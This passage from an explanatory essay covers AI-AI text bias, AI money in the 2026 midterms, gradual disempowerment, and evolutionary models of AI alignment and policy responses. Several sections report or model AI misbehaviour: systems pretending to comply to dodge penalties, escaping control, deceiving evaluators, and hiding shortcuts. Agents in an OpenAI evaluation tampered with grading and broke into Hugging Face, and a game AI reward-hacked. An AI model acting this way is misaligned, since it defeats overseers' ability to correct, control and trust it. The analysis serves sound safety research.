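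A government that relies on AI for defence has a further reason to protect the industry, because limiting AI may seem to help its enemies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes AI as the most important technology for American economic and military competitiveness, but also as deeply unpopular, with 26% of voters feeling positive about it and 46% negative. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, but the White House's national framework, released in March 2026, focused on overriding state rules.

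### AI systems that prefer AI-written text

AI could also take on a larger role through many small decisions if the AI systems that screen and recommend things favour the work of other AI systems. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. They also asked people to choose, to check whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better.

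The table shows how often people and AI models chose the AI-written description.

| Subject | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: AI models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, where people usually preferred the advertisement written by a person. It is less certain for papers and films, because only 13 research assistants made the human choices, six for each subject. The models are also several generations old.

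*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found no detectable preference among models for their own writing over that of other models. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. A shared taste for model-written text is worse for people who write without AI, because it puts them at a disadvantage everywhere, whereas the biases of competing models would partly cancel out if each favoured only its own writing.

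Job applicants who don't use AI may already be at a disadvantage. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the original, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If someone who wrote their own résumé had a 10% chance, an applicant using the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance.

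An applicant who would rather write without AI therefore has a reason to use it anyway. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using AI a "gate tax". Employers can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by letting several models vote. Employers have some reason to do this, because the bias makes them miss good candidates, but they may never find out whom they missed.

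Models also seem to favour AI when they give advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. That may be sensible advice, but the models also overestimated pay, by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. If millions of people take such advice, more money and talent will go into AI than its returns justify.

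### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Companies that want to protect AI from regulation can also try to influence who gets elected. In the United States, they can give unlimited sums to *super PACs*, campaign groups that are not allowed to coordinate their spending with candidates. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections.

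The groups did badly in competitive races. By the day after the election, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which the groups had spent money, and the groups' side had lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They also had a long list of victories, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes these to safe seats that their candidates were always going to win. A donation to a certain winner may still buy some goodwill, so the groups' influence on Congress is probably greater than their record in close races suggests.

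*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that opposition to AI had forced the industry's groups to change tactics before the 2026 midterms. TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described voters' anger over data centres as a factor in several important races. Transformer found that groups campaigning for AI safety did well, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026).

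Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them, and the result does not mainly reflect voters' views on AI. Transformer also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests.

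The election is nevertheless good evidence that a rich industry can't simply buy protection from an electorate that dislikes it. It is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, which is about a time when governments no longer need their citizens' work. When Americans voted in November 2026, they still did nearly all the country's jobs and paid most of its taxes.

### Could people keep control without working?

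Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and the computers, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems received wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects wealth to stay with people but become extremely concentrated, as in the example of the richest tenth. He considers this a serious danger, but a different one from everyone losing influence.

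Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce the rules. People who live on investments or benefits have less to fall back on than people who work. One of his co-authors said that a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, while a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living. The co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another commenter said that AI systems would face at least the same restrictions, so the law would favour a few rich people over everyone else rather than AI over people. That seems right, but it doesn't help the people left out.

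Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main powers and AI companies could lose control if their AI did what they wanted, since there are only a few dozen of them and they would all have a strong interest in cooperating. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. He argues that if a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed, and if it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Davidson replied that leaders could see the first problem coming and change the AI's goals.

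Leaders may also see a problem and accept it. One co-author imagines them taking a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it pleases afterwards. Power that leaders lose doesn't have to go to anyone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, AI can make people lose control just by disrupting what they rely on, even if it gains no control itself.

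The critics' best hope is probably that AI will tell people truthfully where current policies are leading. Voters and leaders could then change those policies, and Davidson expects a slow process to leave them time to do so. He therefore thinks much of the work on this problem can wait until people understand it better. A co-author answered that political leaders already have access to good advisers and often listen to bad ones. Davidson also describes a market in which customers prefer flattering AI and developers stop offering candid answers on subjects that embarrass them. He doubts it would go that far, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and this honesty might carry over to other subjects. The approving ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are a reason to worry about subjects people can't easily check. Waiting also runs into the Collingridge dilemma,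 in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to change once it is entrenched.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as *aligned* AI. Davidson thinks most of the danger would be removed if AI resolved conflicts between its users' wishes as well as a fairly competent person does. He also suspects that moderately misaligned AI wouldn't last, since millions of AI researchers could work on fixing it. Kulveit thinks people could lose influence even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of. Another co-author expects the safest systems to perform much worse than the rest. If so, companies could know how to build aligned AI and still not use it.

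Davidson guesses that the loss of all human power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects gradual disempowerment by default in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, even if developers solve alignment. Both are personal judgements that assume AI will become able to do almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption common to the gradual scenarios. If AI stopped short of replacing most workers, institutions would still need people.

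Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that states that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

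Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969 and saved much of the proceeds in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea found large reserves in the 1990s, and its rulers grew rich while most of the population stayed poor. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions and courts, and Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship, so each country largely kept the kind of government it had before. This supports Davidson's view that people can keep their political power when the state has another source of income. But oil can't replace office workers or soldiers, and most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry, so they could bring the country to a halt by refusing to work.

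## Whether AI's need for humans would keep it beneficial

AI systems still need people to build data centres, supply electricity and pay for new models. Butler thought this dependence would make machines treat people kindly, since the machines' existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". But people don't always treat the animals they depend on kindly. People rely on hens for eggs, for example, and many hens spend their lives in cages. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes a similar danger with AI: people and AI systems can both gain from relying on each other, but the relationship becomes exploitative if one side takes most of the benefit or pushes its burdens onto the other.

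### Reciprocity and kinship

Natural selection sometimes favours helping others, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for this would protect people from AI.

In *direct reciprocity*, an individual helps another and gets help in return. In *indirect reciprocity*, helping gives an individual a good reputation, which leads others to help it. Both can work between selfish individuals, but only while each has something to offer that makes helping it worthwhile. Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer far more capable AI systems, much as ravens have little to offer people. AI systems might still reciprocate with one another and leave people out.

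*Kin selection* favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it favours helping when the relative's benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Copies of an AI model are practically identical and have no kinship with people, so Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI systems favour their own kind. *Group selection*, in which cooperative groups outcompete others, would help people only if groups of people and AI did better than groups of AI alone.

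The argument about reciprocity is strongest for a distant future in which people have nothing left to offer, and applies much less to the years before that. The argument about kinship is right about biology, but Hamilton's rule can work without family ties, as long as the benefits of helping go mainly to those that help. People could try to arrange this by supporting the AI systems that treat them well.

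The economist Tyler Cowen made a related objection in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why someone so worried had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics both have many formal models. He wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and can also use contracts that reward an AI system for good work, as employers do with staff. If the systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

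### Alignment as insurance

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a model that includes something like both ingredients. Its individuals are *AI instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. An instance earns money and attention, which lead to more instances in the next cycle of training and deployment. A *self-directed* instance uses all its resources to multiply. An *aligned* instance uses a share c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, and so leaves fewer successors. These terms describe behaviour, not motives.

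In an ordinary cycle, self-directed instances therefore do better. But each cycle has a probability p of a *shock* that hits all instances at once, such as a failure of shared software or the power supply. After a shock, an instance leaves successors only if it is restored. People restore an aligned instance with probability s, their *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and if s is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind. AI systems may also be able to restore themselves to some extent.

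Alignment therefore insures a lineage against shocks. Suppose that alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources, that a shock comes in 2% of cycles, and that people restore every aligned instance and no others. A fully self-directed lineage dies out in the first shock, while a fully aligned one survives but grows slowly. A lineage in which a fifth of the instances are aligned loses the other four fifths in a shock, but over 50 cycles with one shock it ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

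When people provide only restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours in the long run is:

**aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r**

Here r = 2s − 1, while hA and hH are the capacities of AI systems and people to restore an instance. A result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The p/c term is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get through people's mistakes, and the last subtracts what AI systems can do for themselves. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives:

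| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | Self-repair at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even in the table's best case, four fifths of what AI does is self-directed. Choosing correctly 85% of the time isn't enough here to favour any alignment, even though people who did so would usually seem good judges.

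The intermediate shares depend on instances of the same lineage acting independently, so that some help people while others don't, but copies of one model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all instances in a lineage act together. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the same shock rate and cost and no self-repair, full alignment wins only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%. Researchers could test which case is more realistic by measuring how often copies of a model make the same choice in the same situation.

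### Why helping everyone is not enough

If an AI lineage made people richer and healthier, they could build more data centres, which would benefit its competitors as well as itself. Suppose lineage A uses 10% of its resources to help people, and this raises the resources available to every lineage by 5%. A grows to 0.9 × 1.05 = 94.5% of the size it would otherwise have reached, while lineage B, which did nothing, grows to 105%. Evolution would favour alignment only if the benefit went mainly to the lineages that provide it.

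Rewards in ordinary times do this much better than rescue after a shock. Suppose people give each instance they judge aligned a reward worth a share B of its normal earnings. Selection favours full alignment if:

**r × B ≥ c**

This is Hamilton's rule with relatedness replaced by r, a measure of how selectively people reward AI. If people target rewards with 90% accuracy, r is 0.8, so a reward of 12.5% is enough to offset a cost of 10%. People therefore don't need kinship with AI, as long as they can tell which systems are good for them and reward those systems more. Selective reward is also the part of the model closest to the contracts Cowen asked for.

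People may have the most trouble telling which systems are good for them. They may instead push to bring back the ones they like best. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o after its users protested.

Researchers could in principle measure targeting accuracy by listing models that companies withdrew, recording which ones they brought back, and comparing those with the rest on independent measures of benefit to users. The shock probability is harder to estimate, because Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures of the kind they describe. The simultaneous outages of September 2026 don't qualify, because no lineage was in danger of disappearing.

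### How the incentive can disappear

AI systems could become less dependent on people by investing in backups, spare computers and automatic repair. In the model, selection favours whichever use of the same resources restores more instances. Once self-repair restores more than earning human help does, the aligned share drops straight to zero. Self-repair may advance quickly for software but much more slowly for anything that needs a construction crew or a permit, so the outcome depends a lot on which kind of failure matters most.

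AI can also outgrow the help people provide. Suppose targeting accuracy is 90% and self-repair starts at 1% of the human capacity available to each instance. If the number of instances grows about sixfold while total human capacity stays the same, each instance gets about a sixth as much help, and selection stops favouring alignment. This applies to repairs that take an engineer's time at each site. Lo and Zhao separately treat software patches, which can restore a million copies as easily as one.

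People may lose the incentive to be selective. A company that checks which AI systems deserve support pays for the checks, but companies that don't check also benefit from the better AI. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*, and people tend to provide too little of it because each would rather let others pay. Lo and Zhao model this with one group of people who target their help and another who help at random. With the same shock rate and cost as before and no self-repair, those who target their help would have to make up 71% of the population before selection favoured any alignment, even if they never made mistakes. Checking disappears unless those who check get an extra benefit, and even then it can spread only once enough people are already doing it.

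Lo and Zhao treat selectiveness as a trait that people inherit, and inheritance is much too slow to shape decisions about AI. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. Companies could abandon costly checks within a single budget year.

### When penalties favour evasion

For now, people can also restrict AI systems that behave badly, so they don't have to rely on rewards. In Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty reduces the number of successors that a system leaves. A system that complies with people's wishes loses 10% of its growth, one that pretends to comply loses 15%, and one that multiplies somewhere beyond human control loses 20%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the honest systems and 10% of the openly self-directed ones, but never catch those that pretend to comply.

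The table shows how fast each type grows, as a percentage of its growth with no penalties or costs.

| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a lower penalty, open misbehaviour is best, and with a higher one, pretending to comply is best, because the inspectors' mistakes still harm honest systems but not pretenders.

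The upper limit comes from those mistakes, so better inspection can remove it. If inspectors misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliance would be the best strategy even if the penalty were a complete ban. But if pretending were easier than complying, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy. In Google's accidental training run, it was apparently easier for the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts than to stop taking them. Developers could study this more systematically by comparing how much training a model needs to behave well with how much it needs to pass the tests without behaving well.

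Penalties also work only if people can manage without the AI they want to restrict. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the insurance argument to people, who can keep their own skills in case AI fails. If keeping those skills reduces people's reproductive success by 30% in a normal generation and AI fails in only 3% of generations, selection favours only 10% independence. If a fully independent population could impose a 50% penalty, this one could impose only 5%, which is too little to make a system accept the 10% loss from complying. Reliable AI would thus weaken control over AI because people would have less reason to keep the skills to manage without it, much as an insurer stops training clerks.

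Human control may also mislead people about how AI will behave after that control ends. In simulations that began with strong human control, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation after control ended. In the long run, it fell to between 20% and 48%, depending on the shock rate, cost and targeting accuracy. The decline typically took between 12 and 45 human generations. It can be much faster if people help AI systems at random. With a cost of 5% and 50 AI cycles per human generation, fully aligned systems then shrink to about 8% of their former size relative to self-directed ones within one human generation.

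### Whether some alignment is enough

Selection can favour a positive share of aligned behaviour that is still too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If there is no limit to AI's influence, the required share is:

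**required share = harm / (benefit + harm)**

If a unit of self-directed AI activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for AI to be beneficial overall. A 20% share is enough only if aligned activity does more than four times as much good per unit as self-directed activity does harm, and an 8% share only if it does about twelve times as much.

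Nobody knows the real values, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4% of combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised the figure to 36.4%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, and the results are highly sensitive to the ranges. More frequent shocks, better targeting, a smaller disadvantage from alignment and a lower required share together raised the figure to 99.7%.

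The most questionable assumption is that self-directed activity hurts people. A company that reinvests all its profits is self-directed in this sense, but its customers still get what they paid for. If ordinary trade with self-directed AI left people better off on balance, the required share would be zero. Population size is also a poor measure of how people are doing, since a population can grow while most of its members get poorer.

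Complete dependence does protect people from extinction in the model. If AI cannot restore itself and people become scarce, AI collapses after the next shocks, and the human population can recover. This is the strongest version of Butler's idea, although it gives people a reprieve from harmful AI rather than kind treatment. With enough self-repair, AI can keep growing as people disappear, and the outcome may depend on chance. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, alignment rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52%. In one successful run that Lo and Zhao show, five early shocks slowed AI's growth and gave the human population time to expand. In another run, with only one early shock, people died out.

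### AI that designs its successors

In Harris's model, AI systems depend completely on people because people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, and this allocation is the system's fitness. But AI systems design the descendants. The possible designs form a tree that starts with one original program, and no branch returns to an earlier design.

The Price equation looks only one generation ahead, which can be misleading in such a tree. Suppose program A gets enough computing power for three successors, but every later program in its line gets enough for only 1.1 on average. Program B gets enough for one successor, and every later program in its line gets enough for 1.5. After ten generations, B's line is more than five times as large as A's. Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the *lineage exponent*:

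**lineage exponent = the limit of (number of descendants after t generations)^(1/t)**

The exponent is 1.1 for A's line and 1.5 for B's, since the first generation hardly matters in the long run. Harris also defines upper and lower versions of the exponent for lines that fluctuate too much for the limit to exist. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Selection gradually eliminates the branches with lower exponents.

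Selection can act only on the designs that the programs produce, however, so average fitness can still fall if they keep designing worse successors. Harris shows that average fitness will rise under a condition he calls *η-locking*, in which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average approaches the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. Locking preserves copies of good designs even if later designs are worse. AI developers do something similar when they keep old versions, although an old model loses fitness as its competitors improve.

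Higher fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the systems that benefit them. Harris considers what happens when AI systems can deceive their evaluators. Suppose genuine ability can add up to 10 points to a system's fitness and deception up to 1. Under η-locking, the population's fitness approaches the maximum of 11, so systems with the best ability and no deception eventually lose to systems with both. This would happen even if deception added only 0.01 points, though it would take longer. Complete dependence on people doesn't prevent this and, if anything, gives AI systems more to gain from fooling them.

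The result assumes that ability and deception evolve independently, that their contributions add up, and that evaluators never learn. It also concerns the fitness gained from deception, which can differ from the amount of deception because evaluators may catch only crude lies. If every kind of deception reduced fitness on balance, selection would favour honesty, as Boudry expects. Developers could test this by training pairs of models that differ mainly in how honestly they describe their own work, and checking which model in each pair evaluators score higher.

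Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but he accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the scoring. Lo and Zhao point out that in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

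A few systems can also be disastrous even when the average is high. If 99.9999% of ten million systems are close to the best possible, ten are not, and one of those might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, so his results don't cover agents that cooperate to mislead their evaluators.

### Becoming one evolutionary unit

People and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them together. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises this possibility and compares it with the origin of complex cells. Those cells arose when two kinds of microbe that had lived separately formed a partnership, and their descendants came to reproduce as one. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that AI could similarly become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual"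 (quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

AI already influences how people choose their partners, according to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* But influence alone doesn't make people and AI a new evolutionary individual. Combinations of people and AI would have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on how they are organised, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains.

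*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a simple way to meet these conditions. A law could require every person to have an AI device and every child to receive one with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI system that had learned from the parent. If some pairs of person and device had more children than others, selection would act on the pairs.

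Rainey illustrates selection on pairs with an experiment on red and green bacteria. His colleagues put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded half the mixtures and used samples from the rest to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance, both colours persisted. Selection on a group can therefore restrain competition among its members. But the researchers had to keep choosing the mixtures. Rainey's expectation that partners would eventually stay together without such help rests on theory and other experiments.

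A bigger problem for the inherited devices is that thirty-five human generations take about a thousand years, and AI will have changed radically long before then.

Businesses could go through the same process much faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) imagines a company that stores its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system. Its owners could copy the system to a new location and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the companies that produced the most successful copies. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's decisions.

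Integration would give AI a reason to keep people, but not to let them decide anything. When complex cells formed, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the *mitochondria*, which supply the cell's energy and have lost most of their genes. The cell would die without them, but they can no longer live on their own. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. People could lose control in this way without their minds merging with AI. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats as a further question what would make people and AI together a single thinking individual.

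The comparison with cells shows what could happen but gives little idea of how likely it is. People, unlike mitochondria, can quit, organise and vote. Rainey himself puts today's large language models in a weaker category, systems that change the conditions of human life but don't reproduce together with people. Rainey and Hochberg argue that understanding past transitions could help people steer this one and keep their agency.

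Researchers could look for early signs in companies that run copies of the same AI system at several sites. If new sites resemble the site they came from more than they resemble other companies in the same business, new sites are inheriting traits from older ones. Staff records could then show whether employees who often overrule the AI leave sooner than those who rarely do, even when they were right to overrule it.

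## Ways to change what competition rewards

A society that dislikes the effects of competition on AI can limit which systems people copy, change which ones make money, build them differently, or make sure it can still manage without them. Most of these measures have drawbacks for whoever adopts them, so a company or country that adopts one alone may fall behind its rivals.

### Controlling how AI is copied

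Müller and colleagues want people to control the replication of AI systems and to treat anything that passes traits between systems as genetic material. That includes *adapters*, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and *merges*, which combine the weights of several models. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and complete, because imperfect control favours the systems that can escape it.

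Suppose a million self-copying agents are loose on the internet and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. A sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary agents and half of the hidden ones. After two sweeps, hidden agents make up 71% of the population, up from 0.1%, which fits the centre's argument. But only about 350 agents are left, and their number will keep falling unless the hidden ones at least double between sweeps. Imperfect control can work if it removes agents faster than they multiply, although the survivors may get better at hiding.

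Central control would need the agreement of AI developers, the companies that rent out computing power, and the governments that host them. It would be hard to apply to models with public weights, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. The evidence that partial control backfires comes mainly from antibiotics and pesticides. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would be a much smaller step, and even Boudry supports it.

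Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether a system could become a lineage. They would look for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something can vary them, such as fine-tuning or the system's own rewriting.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, sales or success at evading control.
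- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

An office assistant that keeps notes, rewrites its own instructions, browses the web and loses customers when it performs badly already has four of the five properties. Counting properties alone would flag many ordinary products, so regulators should probably give the most weight to the ability to start new copies.

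Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage. Before release, developers would have to ensure that an agent could not acquire its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and that they could revoke every variant. These conditions limit what an agent can do, so it can't meet them merely by behaving well during a test, as it could with the shutdown tests that Rana and Singh also propose. Their letter includes no numerical thresholds and no trial of the assessment.

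### Liability and lawsuits

Liability changes fitness by making harmful systems more expensive to use. In the earlier example, an insurer that had to pay a victim's full $30,000 loss would find it worth spending $20,000 on checks to catch each wrongly refused claim only if at least 65% of victims sued successfully. If one in five did, courts would have to award each of them nearly $100,000 to make the checks worthwhile.

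Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company worth $50 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover one that large.

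A lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far American courts are willing to go in holding AI developers liable for harm. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If California wins, other developers will have a reason to improve their safeguards too.

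Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. An order against all five would mean that none had to stop while the other four continued, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

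### Rules, taxes and objective tests

A safety rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of neglecting safety. Hendrycks's model is American aviation, where a regulator approves each new aircraft design before it enters service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. He adds that aviation's rules were a response to fatal accidents, and that AI's rules should be in place before such accidents happen. That will be harder, because aviation regulators learned what to test for from crashes.

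Enforcement also has to be strong. In the race model of Han, Pereira and colleagues, if cutting safety makes a team 50% faster, safe teams have the advantage only when unsafe teams have more than a 78% chance of losing everything.

A tax could reduce excessive automation. In the earlier example of seven firms, each ignores the $30 in sales that its rivals lose when it automates a task. A tax of $30 per automated task would lead each firm to automate 35% of its tasks, the share they would choose if they decided together, instead of 65%. The government would have to estimate the lost sales correctly, and foreign competitors might not pay the tax.

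Harris's proposal to allocate computing power by objective tests would also change what competition rewards. His results suggest capping how much computing power any system can receive. Without a cap, a new design can be so successful that it crowds out all the good designs people have kept, even if many of its successors are useless or harmful.

Whoever owns the computers could introduce such a scheme without anyone else's permission. But many things people want from AI, such as tactful advice, are hard to test, and a competitor that rewards whatever sells may grow faster. The evidence for the scheme is a mathematical proof about a simplified world. Rosu and Wang's auditors offer some practical support, since they stopped inventing problems once doing so no longer raised their scores.

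### Changing how AI is built

Developers can also try to give AI better objectives, but this is difficult because a system may score well without doing what its designers wanted. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. It went in circles hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and still scored more than it would have by finishing the course.

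Hendrycks suggests a *moral parliament* to keep an AI from pursuing one value to an extreme. The AI would simulate delegates for several moral theories, giving each theory seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. It would then follow the outcome of the delegates' negotiations and votes. Delegates with different priorities could trade votes, so a theory's delegates could protect what mattered most to them even with 30% of the seats.

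He also proposes giving AIs an *artificial conscience*, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them, and using neural networks to inspect other networks for hidden plans. Requiring honesty would not be enough, because an AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe could report it as safe without lying, and selection might favour such self-deception.

Hendrycks therefore recommends combining imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 1,000. But if a model can fool all three in the same way, they may still miss nearly 10%.

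A developer can adopt these safeguards on its own, but it may lose customers if the safeguards make its AI slower or less obliging. Hendrycks also advises against building AI systems that can suffer, and against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems persist.

### Keeping the ability to work without AI

An organisation can reduce its dependence on AI by keeping trained staff and manual procedures, and by regularly switching the AI off to test them. It can do this without anyone's permission, but the 30 extra clerks in the insurer example cost $3 million a year, which puts the insurer at a disadvantage unless a regulator requires the same of its competitors.

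Institutions have tried to restore skills lost to other technologies. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that autopilots were eroding their skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. But pilots and naval officers are few compared with everyone who now uses AI at work.

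The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical technology. A bank can meet that requirement by moving to another AI supplier, so the law protects against dependence on one company much better than against dependence on AI. Drills can also mislead if managers hold them on quiet days or let staff prepare for weeks. Even trained staff could not check 1,000 card payments a second, so some fallbacks would have to be simpler software.

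### Agreements between rivals

Nearly all of these measures are easier to keep up if competitors adopt them too. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what would make such joint adoption possible. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether good or bad. His main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory.

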